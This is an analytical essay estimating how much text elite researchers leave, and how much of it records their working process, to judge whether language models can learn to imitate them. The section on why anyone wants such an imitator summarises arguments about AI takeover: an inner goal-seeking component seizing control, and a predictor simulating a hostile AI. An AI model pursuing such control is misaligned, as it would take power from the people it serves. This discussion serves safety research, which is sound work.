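# How Much Exceptional Researchers Write Down, and What an Imitator Can Learn From It

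## What an imitator of great researchers would have to learn from

Imitation learning trains an AI system to act as a chosen person or group would, using records of what they did. Language models can learn to imitate researchers this way, mostly from text. How far the method can go with the best researchers depends on what they wrote down, which is mostly finished papers.

In about 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is larger than 2, and for more than 350 years nobody could prove it. Andrew Wiles's *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* (1995) did so in 109 pages, with help from a companion paper he wrote with Richard Taylor. Nearly all of those pages are definitions, lemmas and theorems in logical order, but about five pages of the introduction describe how he found the proof. He started in the late summer of 1986 and spent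 several months on a version of the problem built on the prime 2 before he saw that the prime 3 would work better. In 1991 he dropped one approach for a newer method due to Matthias Flach. He announced a proof in June 1993, but that autumn he realised that the part using Flach's method had a gap. On 19 September 1994, while trying to work out why the repair kept failing, he saw how to make the approach he had dropped in 1991 work.

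Those five pages cover eight years of work. In *Solving Fermat*, an interview for the American public-television science series NOVA, Wiles compared the work to exploring a dark mansion, where he would bump into the furniture of one room for about six months before finding the light switch. In NOVA's film *The Proof* (1997), he said that he never used a computer, but that he sometimes scribbled or doodled and did calculations to look for patterns. Nick Katz, who checked the manuscript in the summer of 1993, says in the same film that he e-mailed Wiles a question or two essentially every day for two months. Wiles answered some of them by fax. That exchange exposed the gap in the proof, but the paper gives it only a few lines of thanks.

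A language model can learn from the 109 pages, which are on the open web, and from the interviews. A web crawler cannot reach a doodle on paper or a fax in somebody's drawer. Most of what the model can learn about the eight years comes from Wiles's own summary, which he wrote when he already knew the outcome.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Its training begins with pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which it learns to predict a huge body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of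 that probability, so a model that gave the true next token a 1 in 8 chance has an error of 3 bits at that point, and one that gave it a 1 in 2 chance has an error of 1 bit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model is called a base model.

The body of text is huge. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text for the model Claude Opus 5. The text came from web crawls, code on GitHub, licensed collections, physical texts, the output of other models, and chats and coding sessions from users who allowed it. If a page of dense mathematics is about a thousand tokens, which is a rough guess, then Wiles's paper is about 100,000 tokens long, and 10 trillion tokens would make 100 million texts of that length.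 The summary gives no breakdown by author, so it doesn't show how much of the total came from people like Wiles.

After pretraining, developers can fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer who wants a model that is good with medical scans fine-tunes it on medical scans, and one who wants an imitator of great mathematicians could fine-tune it on their collected works. Because there are only a handful of such authors, it matters that small sets can be effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, but a stronger model had written those examples. This technique, called distillation, requires a teacher that already has the skill and can produce demonstrations on request, and the great researchers mostly left only their finished papers.

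In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, some of them earn a reward, and training makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. Sometimes the reward comes from people who rate the answers. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, the reward can come directly from the check, and then nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer.

An imitation learner is a system trained to produce what a chosen person or group would produce. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an "imitator" and a "demonstrator", each a rule for picking the next action given everything that has happened so far. Whoever runs the imitator probably wants events to unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting the whole time. This is hard because a single mistake during learning can lead to completely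 different events, and a research project that lasts eight years leaves a lot of room for mistakes.

A base model is close to a pure imitation learner, though it imitates everybody whose text it was trained on. The chatbots that people use learn partly by imitation and partly by practice. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents whose training rewards them for good results and penalises them for straying too far from the probabilities of a purely predictive base model.

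An imitator learns to do what the record shows the demonstrator doing, and a published paper shows someone writing up a result. Given the statement of a lemma, a model trained only on papers will predict what an author who already has the proof would write next. Wiles had no proof in 1988, and his paper contains very little about how he worked from day to day that year.

### Two kinds of record, two shares

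The *result record* is text that presents a finished finding, such as a paper, a textbook or a polished proof. The *process record* is text made during the work, such as notebooks, drafts, letters, failed attempts, discussion threads and the saved history of a piece of code. Katz's e-mails are process record. Wiles's five pages describe the process, but they aren't process record because he wrote them afterwards.

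A published paper reports the result and leaves out most of the process. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, call this loss a "Storytelling Tax", because research branches and backtracks but the paper tells a straight story without the dead ends. They tried to measure the dead ends by studying AI agents, which log every step. In 24,008 runs by 21 models on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost and 59.2% of the tokens. Those percentages probably don't carry over to people, because an agent failing a set task is rather different from a mathematician dropping an idea. Still, a paper can evidently leave out more of the work than it reports.

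Much of the human version is never written down. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a finding that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results (experiments that found no effect) from work funded by the US National Science Foundation. Published papers are also incomplete. Liu and colleagues examined 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers from 2024 and found full instructions in the papers for only 45.4% of them.

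How scarce the useful text is depends on two fractions. The *elite share* is the fraction of a collection's text that elite researchers wrote. The *process share* is the fraction of a researcher's surviving text that is process record. As an invented example, suppose elite researchers wrote one token in a million of a 10-trillion-token collection, or 10 million tokens. If 5% of those are process record, the model has 500,000 tokens of great researchers at work, about five times the length of Wiles's paper. In a real collection, that percentage would likely be lower than the process share of all surviving text, because notebooks are more likely than papers to sit in archives that nobody has scanned.

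The share of text written by great researchers depends on the collection, and a developer can raise it to 100% by fine-tuning only on their writing. This doesn't increase the number of tokens available from them, so any estimate needs to give the absolute amount as well as the share.

The amount of text available to an imitator depends even more on who counts as exceptional. Some people would include only a few dozen researchers, others about a thousand, and others the most-cited 1%. Going from thirty researchers to a thousand multiplies the text by about 33 if they all write equally much, but it also lowers the standard the imitator learns to meet. Choosing researchers by output can also miss exceptional ones. While Wiles was working in secret, he went so quiet that, as his colleague Peter Sarnak recalled to NOVA, one might have supposed he had run out of ideas.

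### Why anyone wants such an imitator

The obvious reason to build an imitator of great researchers is the research it would do, but a good deal of the interest comes from people who worry about AI killing everyone.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a good enough imitator of humans would very likely not take control of humanity and let it go extinct. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would then accept human extinction. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one. Training makes an imitation learner harder to distinguish from people, so an advanced one should avoid such behaviour. They contrast imitation learners with agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible, with no pressure to be human-like.

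Cohen and Hutter address six counterarguments, most of which claim that a goal-seeking part could arise inside the imitator and take it over. One, which goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is that predicting a person very well requires decisions about what to attend to, that those decisions serve a goal, and that most goals are easier to reach with total control. Cohen and Hutter reply that prediction is a very short-term goal, and that the actions of such a part have never had a visible effect outside the computation it belongs to. The simplest model it could have of its own actions therefore covers only their effects within that computation, and gives it no reason to try to control the world outside.

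Critics raise the more basic objection that nobody knows what a person would do with the power to dominate everyone else, because nobody has ever had it. This is a fair point, but it matters only if imitation gives a system that kind of power, and a system that can do roughly what people can do probably won't have it. We can also learn little from the argument about current chatbots, which reinforcement learning has already moved some distance from imitation.

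Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, would have the imitator do their own job. The argument for simulating them, as made in 2022, is that the copies should do at least as well as the originals would have, and could work faster than real time. Even some critics who find many problems with this plan rank it above every other simple proposal, but they doubt how much it can help. In practice, the plan means asking a language model for, say, an essay that a certain researcher will write in 2050. To be useful, the essay has to contain ideas the researcher hasn't had yet, so the model must generalize far beyond its training text. If it generalizes too well, it may predict that a hostile AI will be writing the essays by 2050, and produce one of those. Asking for next year's essay is safer but less useful. The critics measure the gain in bits, each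 of which doubles humanity's chance of survival. Going from 1 in 32 to certainty takes five bits, and they think imitation can supply only a limited number.

Cohen and Hutter's argument applies to an imitator of anyone, but the research plan helps only if the imitator is as good as the best researchers. Although an imitator of typical researchers would supply useful cheap labour, the problems people want solved are open partly because typical researchers have tried them and failed. A model that predicts research papers in general will tend to produce typical ones unless its training or instructions single out the best authors and it has seen enough of their text to learn what they do differently.

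There are roughly four views on whether that can work. Some expect models that learn from published work to fall short of the best researchers, because the literature favours "conclusions over process" (*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, 2026) and more text of the same kind cannot restore what is missing. Others think models can still learn more from the existing record, and that developers can extend it, for instance by having a model guess the unwritten reasoning behind a finished text. A third group would collect the missing record, which is easier now that, as Liu and colleagues point out, researchers who work with AI agents leave a written trace of their dead ends. A fourth group thinks practice can replace the record, since a model rewarded for each correct answer can find its own way to the answers without a great researcher's written example.

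## How much text the best researchers leave

All four views start from the idea that the best researchers left little text behind. Some rough arithmetic can check it. Take the number of elite researchers, and multiply it by the papers each of them published, by the words in a paper, and by the fraction of those words that the researcher actually wrote:

elite text = N × P × W × s

N is the number of researchers, P is papers per researcher, W is words per paper, and s is the researcher's own share of the writing. Dividing the result by the size of a larger collection gives the fraction of that collection these researchers wrote.

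If a thousand researchers each have 200 papers of 6,000 words, they have written 1.2 billion words, counting every word in every paper as theirs (s = 1). If the whole scientific literature consists of 100 million papers of 5,000 words, or 500 billion words, the thousand researchers wrote 0.24% of it. At 0.8 words per token, their papers come to 1.5 billion tokens. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens. The thousand researchers' share of that is 0.0005%, or five tokens in every million.

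Nearly all of these inputs overestimate how much elite researchers write. The worst is s = 1, which assumes they write every word of every paper that carries their name. Hardly any modern scientist does.

### Papers and words

Nobel laureates are a convenient stand-in for the thousand, because committees picked them for the quality of their work and somebody has counted their papers. *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs the publication lists of 545 of the 590 people who won a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry or medicine up to 2016. Because many scientists share a name, the team started with papers that certainly belonged to a laureate, such as the prize-winning ones. They then added papers under the same name that cited these, assuming that scientists often cite themselves. This gave 93,394 papers, or about 171 per laureate, with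 averages of 111 in physics, 155 in medicine and 262 in chemistry. *SciSciNet*, a larger database that took over their list and merged duplicate records, has 87,316 papers, or 160 per laureate. Mathematicians are missing because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

The length of a paper depends on the field and on what one counts. Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch (2026), in *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration*, measured all 109,393 research articles that *PLOS ONE* published between 2019 and 2025. Average length ranged from about 6,400 to 7,700 words, depending on the year and on whether the first author worked in an English-speaking country. Those counts include the reference list, which is of little use to an imitator. Astronomy papers are shorter. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026)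 reports a median main text of about 4,500 tokens (roughly 3,400 words) in 2015 and 6,400 tokens (roughly 4,800 words) in 2025. Educating Silicon, a blog that tried to add up all the text in the world, uses an average of 4,500 words for the whole literature. This section uses that figure too, partly because most elite researchers published before papers got longer.

Assuming that elite researchers' papers are about as long as everyone else's also simplifies the calculation of their share of the literature. Length cancels out, leaving only the number of papers and the share of the writing.

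Educating Silicon also estimates the size of the literature. It starts from a 2014 estimate of 114 million English-language papers on the web, then adds papers in other languages and four to five million for each year since, to reach about 180 million. That makes 800 billion words, or a trillion tokens. The total roughly agrees with Microsoft Academic Graph, the index Li and colleagues used, which held 174.9 million papers in June 2018. *OpenAlex* (2025) reports 271.3 million works in its open index in November 2025, but those include books, datasets and reports. The 100 million in the first sum was clearly too low.

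### Whose words they are

A laureate's name is on 171 papers on average, but other people wrote much of the text in them. The simplest correction is to split each paper equally among its authors. In *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014) analysed 25.8 million items, mostly journal articles, from 1996 to 2011 in Scopus, a large index of journals. Their averages imply about 92 million author names, or 3.6 per item, so an equal split would give each author about 28% of the text. Medical and biological papers tend to have longer author lists. In *PLOS ONE*, Ben-Zion and colleagues found an average of 6 to 6.5 authors on papers whose first author worked outside the English-speaking countries, so an equal share would be about 16%.

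Co-authors don't write equal shares, though. Yang, Pei and Wu (2025), in *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, estimated who wrote what in 730,914 papers. They used papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which authors define their own shortcuts, or macros, and carry them from paper to paper. If a macro in a joint paper had appeared in one author's earlier work, they credited it to that author. In a 2012 paper by Huber and Lindner, they traced 40 macros to Lindner and 8 to Huber, and so gave Lindner five-sixths of the writing.

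The method was tested against the contribution statements that some journals print. Of the people the macros identified as writers, 88% were also listed as writers in the statements, and the macros identified 69% of all the writers listed there. The match with the editing logs of two papers was weaker (a correlation of 0.50), but 14 cases are too few to say much. The method is also biased against junior authors, who have no earlier papers to match. It is better at ranking co-authors than at giving anyone's exact share.

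First authors wrote the most, by a good margin. In large teams, the last author wrote more than the people in the middle. First authors concentrated on the methods and results, and last authors on the introduction and discussion. In many fields the last author is the senior person who runs the laboratory, so a model trained on a famous scientist's later papers would learn the technical sections mostly from students and postdocs. But in economics, where authors often appear in alphabetical order, Yang and colleagues found that they shared the writing fairly evenly.

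An equal split may be a bit low for laureates. *Do Nobel Laureates Create Prize-Winning Networks?* compared laureates in medicine with other scientists who had similar citation records, and found that the laureates wrote a significantly higher percentage of their papers alone. Overall, 0.3 is a reasonable value for s, though it could be as low as one-sixth for someone who runs a large biology group and close to 1 for a mathematician who works alone.

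If more than half of recent astronomy papers were written with help from a language model, then some of the text under a great astronomer's name came from a model. An imitator trained on that text is partly imitating another model. This hardly affects the totals yet, because most of the papers are older.

### The sum again

With the better inputs, a thousand researchers × 171 papers × 4,500 words × 0.3 comes to about 230 million words, or about 300 million tokens. That is 230,000 words per researcher over a whole career of publishing, the length of two or three ordinary books. The total is about 0.03% of the scientific literature, compared with 0.24% using the round numbers, or 0.02% using OpenAlex's larger count of the literature.

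The thousand researchers' papers make up 0.0001% of the 300 trillion tokens of public text, or one token in a million. Even if every one of the papers were in the training text of Claude Opus 5, they would make up at most 0.003% of it.

The 300 trillion figure is adjusted for text quality and repeated training. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues explain the method in a revised version of *Will we run out of data?* (2022). They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text each, or about 1,750 tokens. After carrying the uncertainty in each number through the calculation, they got about 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web. They then assumed that only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, and multiplied the remainder by as much as five because a model keeps learning when it sees the same text several times.

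So the stock counts the same web page more than once, while the sum above counts each elite paper once. A developer could repeat the elite papers as well, which would raise their share up to five times, but still only to about five tokens in a million. The 90% interval for the stock runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. The estimate is also two years old, but that matters much less, because Villalobos and colleagues put the growth of the web at no more than 10% a year, which would add about a fifth at most by 2026.

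That estimate counts text as "good enough" if it is useful for making a generally capable model. An earlier version of the analysis assumed that high-quality text was about half web pages and half curated text, such as books and scientific papers, and estimated about 10 trillion tokens. Epoch AI then raised its figure, partly because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web text can train a better model than curated collections do. But filtered web pages are a poor substitute for great scientists' papers when the goal is to imitate those scientists. For that purpose, the absolute number, about 300 million tokens, is more useful than the share.

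Physicists' 111 papers and chemists' 262 differ by a factor of 2.4, and the word counts differ by a factor of 2.3. The share of the writing ranges from one-sixth to all of it, a factor of six, so co-authorship is the largest source of error of the three, and it is also the hardest to measure. For the thousand researchers, the total is about 80 million tokens if all the low values are right and about 2.7 billion if all the high ones are. Both extremes are unlikely, because every input would have to be wrong in the same direction.

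The sum covers only papers, so it misses a lot of text by researchers who wrote books. Educating Silicon assumes 90,000 words for an average book. At 4,500 words and a share of 0.3, a paper adds only 1,350 words of the researcher's own text, so a single-author book adds as much as 67 papers. If each of the thousand researchers wrote one book, the total would go up by about 40%. Blogs would also add to it. The mathematician Terence Tao, for example, has kept a blog full of mathematics since 2007.

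### From a few dozen people to the top 1%

The estimate depends more on who counts as exceptional than on any of those errors. With thirty researchers instead of a thousand, the same inputs give about 7 million words, or 9 million tokens, which is about ninety times the length of Wiles's paper. A list of thirty might still include the best physicists and chemists of a century.

There is no ready count of how much text the most-cited 1% of scientists write, but Ioannidis and colleagues studied a roughly comparable group, people who published at least one item every year from 1996 to 2011. Of 15,153,100 author records, 150,608 met this condition, just under 1%. They were authors on 41.7% of all the items in the period, and on 87.1% of the 3,190 papers that received more than 1,000 citations.

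A paper counts towards the 41.7% if just one of its authors belongs to the core, even if four others did the writing, so the figure is not the share of the literature that the core wrote. Members of the core averaged 122.7 items each and everyone else averaged 4.9, so the core accounts for only about 20% of the author names. If co-authors wrote equal shares, the core wrote roughly a fifth of the literature. With the same inputs as before (4,500 words and a share of 0.3), the core wrote about 25 billion words in sixteen years.

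The core is also a different group from the most-cited 1%, though the two overlap. One common measure of influence is the h-index. A scientist has an h-index of at least 16 if 16 of their papers have at least 16 citations each. In the core, 110,402 people reached 16, or nearly three-quarters. Outside it, 144,435 did, which is more people but less than 1% of the outsiders. Many influential scientists skipped a year, and publishing every year depends partly on running a big laboratory. The total for the most-cited 1% is probably of the same order, but the second digit is unreliable.

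| Who counts | Researchers | Their own words | Tokens | Share of the literature | Share of public text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few dozen | 30 | 7 million | 9 million | 0.0009% | 0.000003% |
| A thousand | 1,000 | 230 million | 300 million | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| The top 1%, by continuous publishing | 150,608 | 25 billion | 33 billion | about 20% (1996–2011 only) | 0.01% |

The top 1% wrote about twenty times as much per head as the average author. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the average author publishes little. In the Scopus data, 58.2% of author records had papers from only one year, and the median author outside the core had one item. Many of these people were probably students who left research.

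Above that level, writing more no longer indicates a better researcher. A laureate's 171 papers over a whole career is not much more than the 122.7 items a member of the core produced in sixteen years. *Do Nobel Laureates Create Prize-Winning Networks?* found that the laureates had published significantly fewer papers than the scientists it matched them with. Meanwhile, 3,269 people published at least ten papers in each of the sixteen years, and very few of them can have been among the best scientists in the world. So as the cutoff tightens, the text per person stays about the same, and the total falls almost in proportion to the number of people. Someone imitating only the thirty best has about 1/3,600 as much text to learn from as someone imitating the top 1%.

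### What a machine can read

These totals include every paper, whether or not a web crawler could reach it, and much of the literature is behind paywalls. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), a study of 1.8 million articles, found that 42.4% of engineering articles from 2025 were open access, down from 48.3% in 2022. Most of that drop came from changes in where engineers published. MDPI, which makes all its articles free to read, lost share to Elsevier, where 25.7% of engineering articles were open access in 2025. Databases tend to record open access late, so the 2025 figure will probably rise slightly.

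A free article isn't always easy to get as text. *Mining for Species, Locations, Habitats, and Ecosystems from Scientific Papers* (2025) started with a list of 49,438 papers in invasion biology, the study of species that spread into new places, and looked them up in a free search service that covers more than eight million publications. The service had 12,636 of the papers, but full text for only 2,834, under 6% of the list. For the rest of the 12,636 it had only abstracts, which averaged 235 tokens, compared with 7,667 for a full text. A small research group can expect about the same, but a large developer would do much better.

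The format is another obstacle. Almost all papers are PDF files, and Educating Silicon notes that a significant fraction would need software that recognises letters in an image. That software is much less reliable with formulas. The problem is smaller in physics and mathematics, because many researchers post their LaTeX source on the preprint server arXiv, and a model can read every symbol in it. Yang and colleagues collected 1.6 million such files from 1991 to 2023, which is less than 1% of the literature but a much larger part of recent mathematics.

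Developers can get past paywalls by paying publishers for a licence or by using shadow libraries, websites that hand out copyrighted books and papers without permission. Shadow libraries are the largest single supply, with about 100 million papers according to Educating Silicon, but a company that uses them takes on a legal risk.

There is no count of how much of the elite researchers' own work is free to read. At the engineering rate, about 130 million of the thousand researchers' 300 million tokens would be free. At the rate in the invasion-biology search, under 20 million would be. The true share depends a lot on the field. It is probably higher for physicists and lower for chemists and for anyone who published mainly before the 1990s.

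### From Galois to Leibniz

Individual researchers differed more than the averages show. The French mathematician Évariste Galois, who founded the branch of algebra now called Galois theory, had published five articles when he died after a duel in 1832, at the age of 20. According to MacTutor's *Review of Peter Neumann's book on Galois*, an entry in an online archive on the history of mathematics, librarians keep his unpublished manuscripts in 25 files, and many of them are scraps that are hard to fit together. Everything that survives comes to about 100 pages, a little less than Wiles's single paper. Peter Neumann's edition prints almost all of it in French and English, including Galois's deletions and the words he wrote over others, and hardly any other great mathematician's work is so completely in print.

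Other small bodies of work are just as easy to get. Bernhard Riemann's only published paper on number theory is about nine pages long, and it shaped the subject for more than 150 years. His collected works fit into a single volume. The three preprints in which Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002 and 2003, total 68 pages, and anyone can download them. All three mathematicians' work would be about as much reading for a model as one textbook, but it is unclear whether so little text could teach a model much.

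Leonhard Euler, in the eighteenth century, is at the prolific end of the range. The standard catalogue of his works has 866 entries. At the modern average of 4,500 words each, they would total about 4 million words, and the real total is probably much higher because he wrote several long textbooks. The Academy in St Petersburg took until 1830, nearly fifty years after his death, to publish the manuscripts it knew about, and in 1844 his great-grandson found 60 more.

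The Euler-Kommission, a Swiss committee, spent more than a century on the printed edition of Euler and published the last volume in October 2022 (Falk 2022, *GPS, e-banking and more*). The committee wrote in its closing report that the edition of his works, letters and notebooks was still incomplete. A digital edition is meant to come next. Most of his published works are already online as scans of the original printings. The Euler Archive had scans of 832 of the 866 in April 2011, when the Mathematical Association of America hosted it. It now lists more than 850 works, and most entries include copies of the originals. These are images of eighteenth-century pages, mostly in Latin and French, so a model needs a transcription before it can train on them as text.

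Isaac Newton left more than 10 million words, according to *The Newton Project*, a University of Oxford page about the online edition of his papers. That is more than the combined estimate for thirty modern laureates. But much of it has nothing to do with physics. It includes over two million words on the early Christian church, according to the Newton Project's *Introduction to the Texts*, and papers from his thirty years at the Royal Mint.

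Newton is also the best example of how long transcription takes. The project began in 1998, and when the Oxford page went up, the editors had transcribed more than six million of his own words. In 2022 Scott Mandelbrote, one of the project's founders, wrote in the magazine of the European Mathematical Society that the free online edition was "closing in on ten million words". More than fifty people had worked on it, and Mandelbrote admitted that errors in the transcriptions remained easy to spot and slow to correct. Funders have determined much of the order of work, because each paid for particular papers to be finished by a particular date.

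The biggest of these archives belongs to Newton's rival Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who invented calculus independently of Newton and also wrote on philosophy, law, history and much else. The *Leibniz-Edition* page of the Akademienunion, the union of the German academies of sciences, lists about 100,000 sheets, including about 20,000 letters. Visit Hannover, the tourism site of the city that keeps the papers, lists 200,000 pages, which fits if he wrote on both sides, but only 15,000 letters. At 200 words a page, which is a guess, the archive holds about 40 million words. That is nearly six times the estimated total for thirty laureates and a sixth of the total for a thousand.

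Any estimate at the smallest cutoff, thirty people, depends on whether the list includes Leibniz. He would account for most of the text, and without him the total is a few million words. The formula works better for a thousand people, because a few enormous archives affect the average less, but adding Newton and Leibniz would still raise the total by a fifth.

Very little of this is of immediate help to a model. Editors have been working on Leibniz since 1901 and have printed about half of the corpus. They plan 130 volumes and, according to Visit Hannover, hope to finish in 2048. The printed volumes are free online. For the other half, the Leibniz-Edition offers a catalogue of more than 67,000 records, with links to scans of the entire Hannover collection. The catalogue itself has rough transcriptions of only about 3,500 notes, most of them very short.

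The amount of work left also depends on the kind of pages that remain. Around 2014, The Newton Project estimated that 1.4 million words of Newton's mechanics, physics and mathematics still needed transcribing. A heavily rewritten page can take up to twenty times as much work as a clean one, and the hardest are the rough notes from his early mathematics, when he was still working out calculus.

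## How much of that text records the work itself

An imitator probably needs Newton's rough notes most, because his printed books show little of how he got his results. According to Asimov Press' *A Brief History of Lab Notebooks*, he heavily polished *Opticks* for publication in 1704 and left out his workings through physical models.

The process share is easier to estimate when a notebook and the paper that came out of it both survive. Such cases are rare and atypical, because someone has to write a good notebook and someone has to keep it for a century or more, which mostly happens with famous and orderly people. The shares in these cases are therefore closer to an upper limit than to an average.

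### Millikan's oil drops

The American physicist Robert Millikan won the Nobel Prize in 1923, partly for measuring the charge of the electron. He watched tiny charged oil drops between two metal plates. With the plates switched off, a drop fell slowly through the air, and with them on, the electric field pulled it back up. He timed both trips repeatedly and calculated the drop's charge from the two speeds. Now and then the drop caught an ion, a charged particle, and its speed in the field changed. The charges he calculated for one drop were whole multiples of the same small amount, which he took to be the charge of a single electron.

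The California Institute of Technology has put photographs of Millikan's two *Oil Drop Experiment Notebooks* online. The first has 124 numbered pages and runs from October 1911 to March 1912. The second, which Millikan finished in April 1912, has 84. The paper based on them, published in August 1913, has 35. Millikan had started measuring the electron's charge in 1907 but kept no other laboratory notebooks, so there is no comparable record of his first four years on the problem.

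There are six notebook pages for every printed page, but a laboratory notebook is mostly columns of times and voltages, so each page holds less text. If a notebook page holds about 100 words and numbers and a printed page about 400 (both are guesses), the notebooks come to 21,000 words and the paper to 14,000. The process share for this piece of work is then about 60%.

The paper's main table covers 58 drops. Millikan wrote that this was "not a selected group of drops" and that it included every drop from 60 consecutive days, but he had left some out. Online Ethics Center's *The Millikan Case* counts 189 observations in the notebook for that period and 140 in the paper, so about a quarter are missing. Other accounts follow the historian Gerald Holton, who studied the notebooks in the 1970s, and give 140 as the number of drops in the notebooks. That would mean Millikan left out nearly 60%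 of them. One version probably assigns the 140 to the wrong document, and Holton's fits the table better.

People have argued for decades about whether Millikan's omission of some oil drops was fraud. *In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan* (Goodstein, 2000) defends him. The missing drops matter to an imitator because deciding which measurements to trust was a large part of the skill.

Still, the published work teaches more than one might expect. In *Robert A. Millikan meets the credibility revolution*, the economist Nathaniel Wilcox (2016) uses Millikan's 1911 and 1913 papers to study how he designed his experiments. Very small drops slip between the air molecules, so the usual law of air resistance fails for them and Millikan needed a correction. To estimate it, he needed drops affected to different degrees. In 1911 he relied on the drops happening to come in different sizes. In 1913 he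 changed the air pressure on purpose, which varied the effect over a much wider range. Wilcox calls this Millikan's greatest design innovation between the two papers, and anyone can find it by comparing them.

Millikan also explained in print why he distrusted some drops. He couldn't time the fast ones accurately, and air currents and collisions with molecules jostled the slow ones. He preferred drops with times between 10 and 40 seconds but never explained how he chose those limits. A competent physicist could probably have repeated the experiment from the paper, but would have learned much less about when to discard a drop, because most of the evidence on that is in Millikan's notebooks, including the remarks he wrote beside his results.

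### Faraday's diary

Michael Faraday, the English physicist who discovered in 1831 that a changing magnetic field produces an electric current, kept a record of his experiments for about forty years. The printed edition, *Michael Faraday's Diary of Experimental Investigation*, fills seven volumes and more than 3,500 pages. The Spectator's *Faraday's Diary* (1928) gave the manuscript's length as about a million words. Faraday wrote down his failures as carefully as his successes and made many more observations than he needed for the claims he published.

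In October 1845, Faraday saw an unexpected glow in new apparatus for studying magnetism and light. On the 11th he called it a new and striking result, and on the 12th he wrote that there was no guessing what it might lead to. On the 13th he worked out that part of the apparatus had simply got warm, and noted that he had lost an imagined discovery but removed a stumbling block. A model trained only on Faraday's papers would hardly ever encounter him getting excited about something and finding out within two days that he was wrong.

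Faraday's work on gold is a good case for comparing how much he wrote in his diary with how much he published. Between 2 February and 20 December 1856, he studied why very thin films of gold change colour depending on whether light bounces off them or passes through. In doing so he discovered the first metallic colloid, a fluid containing floating metal particles too small to see. Tweney, Mears and colleagues (2002), in *Precipitate Replications*, report that he wrote 1,160 numbered diary entries on this research, roughly 300 manuscript pages, and that more than 600 of his microscope slides and other specimens survive. If his sixteen thousand numbered entries total a million words, they average about 60 words each, which gives some 70,000 words on gold. He published one paper on the work, with 37 printed pages, or about 15,000 words. The process share, meaning the diary's share of the combined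 words, is therefore a little over 80%.

Even that record wasn't enough to repeat the work. Tweney and colleagues, a group of psychologists, tried the first experiments in the series, in which Faraday made gold settle out of a solution as a solid. They expected a warm-up exercise, but Faraday had written only that he prepared a "standard weak solution of Gold", without giving its strength. They bought two kinds of gold chloride, but both left deposits in water, so they couldn't tell how strong their solutions were. In the end they dissolved 217 milligrams of pure gold wire in a mixture of acids and used that instead.

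Repeating the experiments also helped explain why Faraday began by making gold settle out of a solution. Chemists had long known how to do this, and some historians had put his choice down to declining powers. Tweney and colleagues made the solution, the colloid and the settled gold, and compared them. In ordinary light, the ruby-red colloid is a clear fluid, much like the solution. When they sent a narrow beam through the tubes, the solution stayed dark, while the colloid lit up along the beam and the settled gold also scattered the light. Their explanation is that Faraday began with gold he knew to be in particles and learned how it looked in both kinds of light, which gave him something to compare with the red fluid when he came across it. He never wrote down that reason, so a reader can't learn it from the diary alone.

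Faraday also left an unfinished draft of a paper on a balance for measuring very weak magnetic forces. He built and calibrated the balance from July to November 1852 and recorded the work in almost a thousand diary entries. In the draft, he described the instrument at length and pasted in slips of paper that pointed to some 200 entries and groups of entries. The draft would be more useful to someone building the balance than the article he published in 1853, which concentrated on the theory and the results and cut the long discussion of calibration and controls to one paragraph. He may have cut it because another physicist, John Tyndall, had already covered much of the same ground.

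Over Faraday's whole career, the two kinds of text are more evenly balanced. His collected papers fill four volumes. At 500 pages each and 400 words a page, they would come to about 800,000 words, compared with a million in his diary, so about 55% of the text would record the work itself. Counting his letters would raise that share.

### Pasteur's vaccine

With Millikan and Faraday, the paper is thinner than the notebook. In Louis Pasteur's case the two disagree.

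In a famous experiment in May 1881, at a farm in Pouilly-le-Fort near Paris, Pasteur vaccinated about half of some fifty sheep against anthrax and then injected them all with anthrax microbes. Within days, nearly all the unvaccinated sheep were dead and nearly all the vaccinated ones were healthy. Pasteur had recently announced a way to weaken the anthrax microbe by exposing it to oxygen, and he let readers believe that he had made this vaccine the same way.

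Pasteur left about a hundred laboratory notebooks and asked his family to keep them private, and they stayed in the family until 1964. The historian Gerald Geison studied them and showed in 1995 that Pasteur's assistant Charles Chamberland had weakened the microbe in the Pouilly-le-Fort vaccine with a chemical, potassium dichromate, instead of oxygen. Pasteur seems to have been in a hurry, because he had agreed to a public trial before the oxygen method was reliable.

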